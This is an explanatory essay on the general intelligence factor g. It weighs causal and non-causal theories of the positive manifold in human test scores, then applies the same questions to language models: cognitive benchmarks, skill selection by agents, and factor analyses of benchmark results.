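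Suppose a question has an executive part and a verbal part, and a person must pass both to answer correctly. For people with a 90 percent chance of passing the executive part, raising the chance on the verbal part from 50 to 90 percent raises their overall chance from 45 to 81 percent. For people with a 30 percent chance on the executive part, the same improvement raises it only from 15 to 27 percent. Weak executive processes are a bottleneck that reduces the effect of other abilities on scores. People with weak executive processes do badly on tests of every kind, which makes the scores correlate.

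Some of the best evidence comes from experiments by John Duncan and colleagues. People watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters on one side, and had to follow a signal near the end telling them which side to watch next. Some ignored the signal, although they could repeat the instructions correctly afterwards. Almost everyone with a fluid-reasoning IQ below 85 did this, and practically no one above 100 did. Studies of brain injuries support the same conclusion. In one study, damage in certain frontal and parietal regions lowered fluid-reasoning IQ by 6.5 points, while the same amount of damage elsewhere lowered it by one point.

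The theory also deals with the objections to Thomson. In the theory, a test's g loading depends on how much executive control it needs, not how many elements it uses, so a narrow test like Raven's can have a high loading. Repeating digits backwards needs more control than repeating them forwards, which would explain why the two tasks do not correlate more strongly.

The theory predicts that tests correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers, because weak executive processes would hide low scorers' other differences. Some studies have found this pattern, but van der Maas and colleagues reported in 2006 that researchers had not replicated it consistently.

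Another possible objection is that the theory differs little from causal g, since it attributes most of the correlations to one small family of processes. Kovacs and Conway answer that different tests use different executive processes, and that no single process has to be involved in every test. They also accept that other causes, including mutualism, may contribute. That makes their theory plausible but hard to refute, because finding that executive processes do not fully explain the general factor would not count against it.

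### Whether g is a statistical myth

Shalizi's essay attacks the usual argument for causal g, which infers a general cause from the general factor. His main point is that if every correlation in a table is positive, linear algebra guarantees that one component will account for more variance than any other and that every test will load positively on it. The general factor is then just another way of describing the positive correlations, so it can't also be evidence of what causes them.

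Shalizi found that the factor often accounts for much of the variance, although the theorem does not guarantee this. He filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive values, and a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average. When he limited the correlations to below 0.5, the average fell to 29 percent. A large share is therefore not impressive in itself, at least for a few tests with fairly strong correlations.

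A good fit to a one-factor model is harder to get by chance. In Shalizi's first random table, the factor implied a correlation of 0.52 between two tests that correlated at 0.24. The model fits the UK Biobank scores much better than that, so those scores have a regularity that most tables of positive correlations lack. But Thomson's independent elements produce the same regularity. Shalizi thinks they produce too much of it, because his simulated tests pass a check for a single factor that real IQ batteries fail.

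He also claimed that the correlations are positive because psychologists design tests that way, and keep a new test only if it correlates with the old ones. Here he was on weaker ground. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* is a partisan reply, but it lists published studies of batteries whose designers had no wish to find a general factor:

- The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery was meant to measure separate broad abilities, and its manual ignored any general factor. All the correlations among its 29 tests were positive, from 0.05 to 0.73.
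- The designers of the Cognitive Assessment System rejected g and set out to measure four separate processes. In 2001 Timothy Keith and colleagues found that its general factor was statistically indistinguishable from that of a later Woodcock-Johnson battery.
- Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, devised tasks to study the stages that all children go through, and had no interest in ranking them. When researchers gave 27 such tasks to 150 children, every task loaded on a general factor, at between 0.32 and 0.80. The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have raised the loadings.

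When Johnson and colleagues gave three test batteries to the same adults, all 861 correlations between tests were positive, including those between tests by different designers, who could not have arranged this in advance. The best-known counterexample is weak. In 1964 J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between various tests were close to zero, but he had mostly tested university students. When George Alliger corrected for range restriction and similar problems in 1988, all the correlations were positive.

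So psychologists discovered the positive manifold rather than creating it through their choice of tests. But this answers only half of Shalizi's case. Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap theory all explain the positive manifold without a causal g. Even according to the blog post, sampling theory accounts for the correlations as well as g does. The post's fallback is a comparison with height, which is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet people really do differ in it. This is a good defence of psychometric g as a measure, but it gives no reason to think that g causes anything.

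### What the genetic evidence adds

Researchers can't settle the question from correlations between scores, so some have turned to DNA. Using UK Biobank, de la Fuente and colleagues estimated how strongly common single-letter variants in the genome were associated with scores on each of the seven tests. They then checked whether the variants that went with high scores on one test also went with high scores on the others. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean two tests have the same genetic influences, and 0 would mean their influences are unrelated.

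All the genetic correlations were positive. They ran from 0.14 to 0.87, with an average of 0.53, and in a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people who took four other tests the average was 0.52. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance in the seven tests, but its share differed enormously from one test to another:

| Test | What people do | Genetic variance due to the general factor |
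|---|---|---|
| Trail making | Touch numbers and letters alternately, in order | 95% |
| Tower rearranging | Work out how many moves a rearrangement takes | 73% |
| Symbol-digit | Match symbols to numbers against the clock | 69% |
| Matrices | Choose the piece that completes a pattern | 68% |
| Verbal-numerical | Solve short word and number problems | 51% |
| Pairs memory | Remember where matching cards are | 42% |
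| Reaction time | Press a button when two cards match | 9% |

Causal g would easily explain the positive genetic correlations, because any variant that affected the one capacity would affect every test. It also predicts that such a variant should affect each test in proportion to the test's loading. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions of the genome associated with the general factor, 27 of which showed no significant departure from this pattern. This gives causal g only modest support, because single variants have tiny effects and departures are hard to detect. The researchers also found 21 regions that broke the pattern and had no significant link with the general factor.

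The other theories can explain shared genetic influences too. Thomson's elements might depend on genes, and in a version that Britt Anderson proposed in 2001, any two tests rely on brain cells that some of the same genes help to build. In mutualism, a genetic variant that raised only the limit for memory would, over the years, slightly raise vocabulary and every other ability, and a study of adults would link the variant to all of them. Process overlap theory fits the table especially well, since the two tests with the highest shares, trail making and tower rearranging, both test executive processes.

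The results count most against the idea that g is simply speed. Reaction time is the most direct measure of speed in the battery, and it shares the least with the general factor. Trail making and the symbol-digit test are also timed, though, so speed at more complicated tasks could still play a part. The results also make it unlikely that abilities correlate only because good food and good schools help all of them, a possibility Shalizi had raised. De la Fuente and colleagues say their findings are not enough to determine the cause of the positive manifold, and they caution that everyone in the study had European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom.

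The heritability of g does not show that g is a real trait. Shalizi notes that height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so their sum is too, but nobody would consider that sum a real trait.

### What there would be to build

If causal g exists, researchers could try to identify it and build more of it into machines. For example, if it were the efficiency of some basic operation in the brain, an engineer who improved the corresponding operation in a machine could expect the machine to get better at vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles at once. Nobody has identified such an operation, and the known candidates each explain only a small part of g, but the evidence does not rule one out.

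If g is only a summary of test scores, AI researchers have no single thing to build. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude that if mutualism is right, searching for g in the genes or the brain is useless. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. An engineer who followed Thomson would have to add a great many separate elements, while one who followed van der Maas would design abilities that improve one another as they develop. Process overlap theory comes closest to offering a single target, because better executive control would raise scores on many tests, but only until some other ability limited them.

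All of these theories are about people. A positive manifold among AI systems could have a different cause, such as the similar text developers train them on.

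## Breadth of skill and flexibility in choosing a skill

A g score ranks a person among other people, but it doesn't describe how the person does a job. Any person or machine that does a job needs skills, has to choose which of them to apply, and sometimes has to learn a new one. Breadth is the number and variety of skills available, and flexibility is the ability to choose among them and learn new ones.

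Suppose two office assistants, Ana and Ben, have the same twenty skills, such as translating a letter, drawing a chart and checking an invoice. Both perform each skill correctly 90 percent of the time. Ana always sees which skill a situation calls for, while Ben picks the right one only half the time unless someone tells him. If an examiner gives them twenty tests, each with the name of the skill at the top, both will score 90 percent.

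Then a customer complains about a bill, and handling it takes three skills that nobody has named. Ana's chance of getting all three steps right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. Ben chooses the right skill only half the time, so his chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 at each step and 9 percent for all three. Teaching Ben a twenty-first skill would improve his result on a longer exam but not help him with the complaint. If the complaint were in Finnish, which neither can read, Ana's good judgement would not be enough either, and the better assistant would be the one who learned Finnish faster.

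### Fluid and crystallised abilities

Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge is similar, but not identical, to the one between flexibility in choosing a skill and breadth of skill. *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor* (Kvist and Gustafsson, 2007) describes fluid reasoning as the capacity to solve new and complex problems, for example by working out a rule from a few cases. Psychologists usually test it with Raven's matrices or with number series to continue. Crystallised knowledge is how broadly and deeply a person has learned a culture's language, information and concepts. The usual tests cover vocabulary and reading. In one item, people have to find the two opposites among "beautiful", "old", "sad", "fast" and "young".

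Crystallised knowledge is part of a person's stock, and people need fluid reasoning when nothing in the stock fits. Ana's advantage over Ben is that she chooses well among skills they both have, which neither term quite covers.

Fluid and crystallised abilities change differently with age. Average scores on matrix puzzles peak in early adulthood and then decline, while vocabulary usually keeps growing into late middle age. Comparing young and old people at a single date exaggerates the decline, because later generations have scored higher on matrix puzzles at any given age. But researchers who follow the same people into old age also find a decline. A lawyer of sixty may therefore know far more than she did at twenty-five but be slower at solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

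Cattell thought fluid ability came first. According to his investment theory, a young child has one general ability to see relations, which applies to any material and develops as the brain matures. The child invests this ability in learning skills such as reading and arithmetic. These crystallised skills also depend on effort, interest and good teaching. A large vocabulary, for example, partly results from past reasoning, because people learn most new words by working out their meaning from context. The theory offers another explanation of the positive manifold: children who reason well learn faster in every subject, so scores in different subjects correlate.

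### How close fluid reasoning comes to g

If Cattell was right, fluid reasoning should be the same as g, not just one of the broad abilities below it. In 1984 Jan-Eric Gustafsson fitted a hierarchy of factors to the test scores of 981 people and found that fluid reasoning correlated perfectly with the g at the top. Several later studies had the same result. But John Carroll did not find a perfect correlation when he re-analysed Gustafsson's data, and in 2003 he narrowly failed to find one in other data.

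Kvist and Gustafsson suspected that some studies had failed because they mixed people with very different opportunities to learn. Someone who reasons well but has never had lessons in a language will not know its vocabulary, so the link between reasoning and knowledge should be weaker in a mixed group. They tested this on about 3,570 adults being considered for job training in Sweden, a third of whom had gone to school abroad. The non-European immigrants scored 3.4 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on crystallised knowledge, which the tests measured largely through Swedish reading and vocabulary, but only 0.4 below on fluid reasoning.

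In the whole sample, fluid reasoning loaded 0.83 on g. When Kvist and Gustafsson analysed the Swedish-schooled, European and non-European groups separately, the loading was 0.98 or 0.99 in each. The investment theory predicts this pattern, but they acknowledge that the theory has had little other support. Studies that follow people over time have mostly not found the predicted effect of fluid reasoning on later knowledge.

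A study can also report a perfect correlation because it is too small to detect an imperfect one. Matzke, Dolan and Molenaar (2010), in *The Issue of Power in the Identification of “g” with Lower-Order Factors*, calculated how likely several published studies were to distinguish g from another factor if the true correlation between them was slightly below 1, usually 0.95. Gustafsson's study had a 60 percent chance, and most of the others had less than 30 percent. One analysis by Johnson and Bouchard, using 42 tests, had a 99 percent chance and still found a nearly perfect correlation between g and fluid reasoning. However, a model with no separate fluid factor fitted their data better.

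Other researchers have reported perfect correlations between g and working memory, or between g and a mixture of verbal and mathematical ability. These results cannot all be right unless the abilities are all the same. *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs*, a study of a children's IQ test in France, Spain and the US, estimated a correlation above 1 between g and fluid reasoning. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the data could not support a reliable estimate.

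Even a true correlation of 1 would not prove that fluid reasoning and g are identical. Matzke and colleagues point out that height and weight could correlate perfectly in a group of growing children and still be different things.

### What practice improves

If practice could raise fluid reasoning, it might help people with almost everything they do. Companies have sold brain-training games on roughly this promise. Researchers distinguish near transfer, in which practice at one task improves performance on similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it improves performance on very different ones. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) gives the example of studying algebra. If it improved a student's geometry, that would be near transfer, and if it improved their Chinese, that would be far transfer.

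Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses, covering almost 22,000 people who had trained their working memory, played video games, or learned chess or music, among other things. Training improved performance on tasks similar to the one practiced (near transfer). The average effect on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two points on an IQ test. This effect fell to zero when they corrected for journals' preference for positive results and used only studies with an active control group, whose members also did an engaging activity and so had similar reasons to expect an improvement.

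Other reviews are less one-sided. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of training in executive processes, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Gobet and Sala would attribute the four far-transfer results to placebo effects, publication bias and chance, and their comparison with active control groups makes this plausible. Even near transfer isn't guaranteed. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reports an average near-transfer effect of 0.14 across the six relevant trials, which included 376 people with mild cognitive impairment. The margin of error ran from −0.23 to 0.50, so the true effect could be zero.

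Someone who practises repeating digits for a month will probably get better at digit memory, and perhaps at similar tasks, but not at vocabulary or arithmetic. This will raise their total score on a test battery that includes all three without raising their g.

### Sorting cards by a rule that changes

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test comes closer to measuring the difference between Ana and Ben. The examiner lays out four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and asks the person to match each new card to one of them. The examiner doesn't say which feature to match, only whether each answer is right. After a run of right answers, the rule changes without warning. Almost anyone can match cards by colour, so the hard part is finding the rule and giving it up when it stops working. Typical errors are going back to a rule that the feedback has ruled out, and finding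 the right rule but then drifting away from it.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten language models this test and two others in a benchmark called NeuroCognition. Their version changes the rule after five right answers in a row. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took. A player who makes one mistake after each change gets 5/6, or about 0.83, so scores near 0.8 are very good.

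The second test consists of matrix puzzles, some made of pictures and some of strings of letters, digits and symbols. In the third, players search for tokens hidden in boxes. Each token, once found, moves to a box that has not yet held it, so a good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for pointless guesses. The harder version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token.

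The models saw a record of all their earlier moves, because they would otherwise have had no memory of them. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore tested 11 young adults both with and without such a record. Here are the scores of four of the models, and of the people with the record:

| | Picture matrices | Hard box search, text | Hard box search, images | Hard card sorting, text | Hard card sorting, images |
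|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| People | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The human score for picture matrices comes from an earlier study. On the text matrices, nine people got about 44 percent right. GPT-5 got 54 percent when it chose from eight options and about 60 percent when it wrote its own answer. The best models were at or above the human level on text and mostly below it on pictures.

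Some of the low scores on pictures had little to do with reasoning. In the hard image version of the box search, on average 83 of Claude Sonnet 4's 144 guesses were for boxes that didn't exist, which suggests that it could not read the grid. Card sorting gives clearer evidence about flexibility, because several models did well even with images.

Qwen3-VL-235B had the best score of all ten models on picture matrices but was among the worst at card sorting. In the easier text version, when it could choose a rule that the feedback had already eliminated, it did so 73 percent of the time. So a model can be comparatively good at a standard test of fluid reasoning and bad at switching rules.

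The human samples behind these results were small, and all ten models date from 2025, so much stronger ones are now available. The instructions also told people and models which features might matter and that the rule could change. Players only had to choose from a list of three or four rules, whereas an assistant at work may have hundreds of skills and no list of likely ones.

### Agents with a library of skills

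AI developers now face this problem in practice. An agent is a language model that works through a job in steps, using files and programs. Developers can extend it with "skills", which are files of instructions for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The agent first reads only each skill's name and a short description, then opens the full file if the skill looks relevant. Breadth of this kind is easy to add. By one count, the number of publicly listed skills rose from 2,179 to 40,285 in under three weeks in early 2026.

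Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested whether agents find the right skills as the skill library grows. They gave three models 82 tasks, always installed the skills each task needed, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. They also asked the same models to choose skills from the library without doing the tasks.

| | No irrelevant skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
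| Needed skills that agents opened while working | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Needed skills that models picked when only choosing | 98.4% | 73.9% |
| Runs in which agents opened no skill | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| Tasks solved at least once in three tries | 51.6% | 38.6% |

With the large library, the models could still recognise most of the skills they needed, but they opened barely a quarter of them while working. In most of the failures, they went ahead without a skill, and they rarely opened a wrong one. In one run, a model planned to open three skills for simulating a car's cruise control, opened only the first, and failed the task.

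A longer list alone doesn't explain the problem. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the details of the irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, and the share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 19 to 64 percent. Asking agents to plan their use of skills before starting raised the share only to 45 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a working agent has to treat each description as an instruction to follow if the occasion arises, while a model that is only choosing skills compares the descriptions with the task. They inferred this from the agents' behaviour, without examining the models' internal workings.

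A model can sometimes do a task without opening the skill for it, because it already knows how. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81 percent of the needed skills when no irrelevant ones were installed and 31 percent when 1,000 were, yet its success rate fell only from 65 to 62 percent. The three main models depended more on the skills, solving an average of 29 percent of the tasks with none installed.

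Two other studies differ on how large a library can get before problems appear. In *Skill-Use* (2026), the main drop came when the library grew from one skill to ten, again mostly because agents opened no skill at all. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) puts the limit at about 50 to 100 skills for the GPT models it covers. That study measured only the choice of skill, using artificial libraries, and it warns against adding similar skills. Liu and colleagues drew their irrelevant skills at random, which may be why their models still chose fairly well from a library of 1,000, since the number of skills matters less when they are easy to tell apart.

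A fairly simple remedy is to change the harness, the software around the model, so that a model first selects at most five skills and the agent then receives only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this change raised the share of tasks solved from 38.6 to 51.6 percent, matching the result with no irrelevant skills.

### Choosing as a skill in its own right

If developers can add the choice of skills as a separate step, choosing looks like a twenty-first skill, which Ben could learn as he learned the other twenty. Developers can also train models to choose. Haznitrama and colleagues note that a program can generate many tests like theirs for use as training data. People can practise switching too. The editorial *Cognitive and Brain Aging* describes a study in which older people who practised switching between rules got better at similar tasks.

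Much of this objection is right. None of these experiments requires a separate faculty of choosing, and practice can turn a problem that once needed flexibility into a routine. A person needs fluid reasoning to solve their first matrix puzzle but may solve the thousandth mostly by habit. Testers often can't tell which of the two they are measuring in a language model, because they don't know how many similar puzzles were in its training data. This is one reason the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

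Still, choosing differs from a skill like translation because it can get harder as an agent learns more skills. Learning to translate doesn't make Ben worse at drawing charts, but it gives him one more skill to choose from. Having other skills in the library made Liu and colleagues' agents less likely to use the ones they needed. An agent that chooses well among twenty skills may therefore choose badly among a thousand, even if it can carry out all of them.

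Training in one kind of choosing may also do little to improve another. The older people who practised switching improved on similar tasks but not on less similar ones. Among the ten models in NeuroCognition, scores on the hard text version of card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with scores on another benchmark that makes models switch between tasks. With so few models, that correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Choosing may be many narrow skills that each work in familiar situations, rather than one general skill.

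The distinction between breadth and flexibility is still useful for designing tests. A tester can measure a system's breadth by naming the skill that each task requires, then measure how well it chooses skills by removing the names and adding irrelevant skills. A system that chooses well only from a library of skills it trained on has learned to use that library, so good choices from an unfamiliar library would be much better evidence of flexibility.

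## Whether AI systems show a g factor

Researchers look for g in AI systems by repeating the psychologists' calculation with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which takes this approach, calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. The method needs only a table of scores and would work just as well for cars, so finding a factor does not imply that models and people have similar minds.

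Studies of language models have consistently found a positive manifold, or something very close to one. Its cause is harder to establish, because a collection of models differs from a sample of people in ways that could by themselves produce positive correlations.

### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, though a few were slightly below zero. Three factors described the scores best. The largest covered comprehension tasks, such as summarising news articles, and accounted for 33 percent of the variance. The second covered predicting the next word of a text (31 percent), and the third covered reasoning, including mathematics (17 percent). With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly, but a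 second method better suited to small samples gave nearly the same factors.

These results don't rule out a g above the three factors. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with next-word prediction. Psychologists fit g to correlations like these between people's broad abilities. Burnell and colleagues did not try to fit g, and their sample was probably too small for it. For example, the correlation between reasoning and next-word prediction was 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.53.

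A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found one dominant factor. It used 12 tests and 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance (an early draft reported 85 percent). Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four of the broad abilities in CHC theory, including fluid reasoning, below the general factor, but that model failed. A general factor alone didn't fit well either, so they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

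In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac, so the factor among models looks stronger. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, and longer tests give less noisy scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests, and nine of the 12 tests were groups of questions from one benchmark, MMLU. Three of these, on specialised knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they measured almost the same thing.

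Studies of newer models have also found one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance and that up to three factors are larger than chance would produce.

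The first principal component accounted for a smaller share of the variance, about half, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

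Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematical and coding abilities had little in common, the gap should be much wider.

### Newer models are better at everything

Scores on different tests can correlate simply because they all rise over time. Suppose developers improve coding and legal knowledge by separate methods, so that the two scores are unrelated among models released in the same year. The average score on each rises by ten points a year, and scores within a year have a standard deviation of five points. Over five years, with equal numbers of models from each year, coding and law will correlate at 0.89, because the yearly rise they share accounts for 200 of the 225 units of variance in each score. Psychologists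 avoid this problem by comparing children with others of the same age, since reading ability and shoe size both increase with age and would otherwise correlate strongly.

Krakauer measured how much this matters. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the table was empty. Old models predate many of the benchmarks, and developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks. His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five of a core set:

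- MMLU, the multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects
- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, science questions at graduate level

The first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. To remove the time trend, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each score's difference from the line. Release dates alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark's scores. The remaining differences still formed a positive manifold, with all ten correlations positive and averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77 percent of the variance. The time trend therefore inflates the general factor among these models but doesn't create it.

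The 77 percent figure is for a component from only five benchmarks. A factor would account for less, roughly 71 percent, between the 66 percent Ilić and Gignac found and the 75 percent Haznitrama and colleagues found.

### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer also looked at each period separately, using four of the five benchmarks (all except GPQA Diamond):

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
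|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his interpretation, the general factor peaked and then declined. Until early 2024, all laboratories kept training larger models on more text, which improved every score together. They then began to specialise, for example by building models that reason at length before answering.

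The 64 percent figure comes from only four models, too few to show a decline. For the previous period, which had seven models, Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores on each benchmark to remove any real correlation. The first component still reached 64 percent in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that large even more often. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not statistically confirm a second factor in any period.

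The fall from 92 to 80 percent has better support, because both periods have a statistically significant general factor. But the comparison is between eight models and seven, and rising scores, as well as specialisation, could have caused the fall. The average score on the five core benchmarks rose from 59 percent in the earlier period to 80 percent in the later one. As scores approach the maximum, they differ less between models, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

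Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. His evidence is that when he subtracted the first component from the scores on the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

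The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of structure. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and grade-school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This pattern looks somewhat like the broad abilities below g in people, although only a tenth of the original variance remained after the subtraction.

### Size and near-copies

Models also differ widely in size, which developers measure by the number of parameters, the values set during training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factors found in earlier studies largely reflected model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, with tasks ranging from detecting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between the groups was 0.64. After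 he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average fell to 0.48.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the groups of questions shared. When Kearns used a model in which size influences the abilities behind the scores, he found two large factors instead, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent.

Size clearly contributes to the general factor, but these results don't show that it explains the whole factor. The dominant factor shared only about 47 percent of its variance with size. The correlation that remained after the correction, 0.48, is about as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people. Two large factors could also share a higher-order g. Ilić and Gignac also found a moderate correlation (0.54) between their general factor and the number of parameters, with most of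 the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters.

Another difficulty is that many models are near-copies of one another. Developers often take an existing model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models with only 64 distinct architectures. A sample of hundreds of variants of a few originals holds much less information than a sample of as many unrelated models, and differences between the originals can dominate the correlations.

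Ilić and Gignac dealt with this problem most thoroughly. They started with 3,862 models and used a clustering program to remove near-duplicates. They then dropped models with the same number of parameters and very similar names, along with some that were no longer on the website, which left 591. The results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models. This is reassuring, but not conclusive, because two models with very different names can derive from the same original.

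### Shared training and known tests

None of these studies controls for what the models learned in training. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so a model that has learned more from it will probably do better on history, law and medicine at once. This could produce a positive manifold even if each model stored and used its knowledge of each subject separately. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, by which they mean knowledge and skill acquired in training. Their tests can't settle the question because none was a good measure of fluid reasoning.

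Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. They can collect training material for all of them, and a company with more money can do this better for each one. People who take an IQ test have rarely spent years preparing for its subtests. If they had, and richer families had bought more preparation, the scores would partly measure wealth.

Saturation, by contrast, makes correlations smaller. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and concluded that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But early models have no MMLU-Pro scores, so the comparison covers only later models, many of which already scored near the top of HumanEval. HumanEval may have been too easy to reveal differences in their programming skills.

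Correlations also depend on the range of models compared. Epoch AI points out that one of its measures covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order, so correlations with this measure tend to be high. Another benchmark includes only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so different benchmarks are more likely to rank them differently.

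### One scale for models and benchmarks

A general factor can be a convenient summary even if it has no single cause. Epoch AI publishes one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. The main problem in building such an index is that few models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so an average score would be too high for a model tested only on easy ones.

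Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. Their formula is:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original version used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

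On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty and slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 31 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for GPT-5. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took. The S-shaped curve also reduces the effect of saturation. If two models both score 99 percent on an easy benchmark, their relative positions depend mostly on harder ones.

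The index assumes a single capability, so it can't be evidence that one exists. Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption is false and use it because it is simple. The formula's errors are still informative because they differ between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

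### Tasks that are easy for people

A single scale works much less well when people's scores are included. Most people get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. For many models it is the other way round. The index gives each benchmark only one difficulty, so it can't represent the puzzles as easier than the science questions for people but harder for many models.

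In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version with four scales instead of one. They added nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark gives its own weight to each of them. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
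|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, visual physics | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models |

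AI models lead in science partly because the benchmarks reward recall across a whole field, and even specialists know only part of their field. On a set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent, but this doesn't mean the model was better at doing chemistry.

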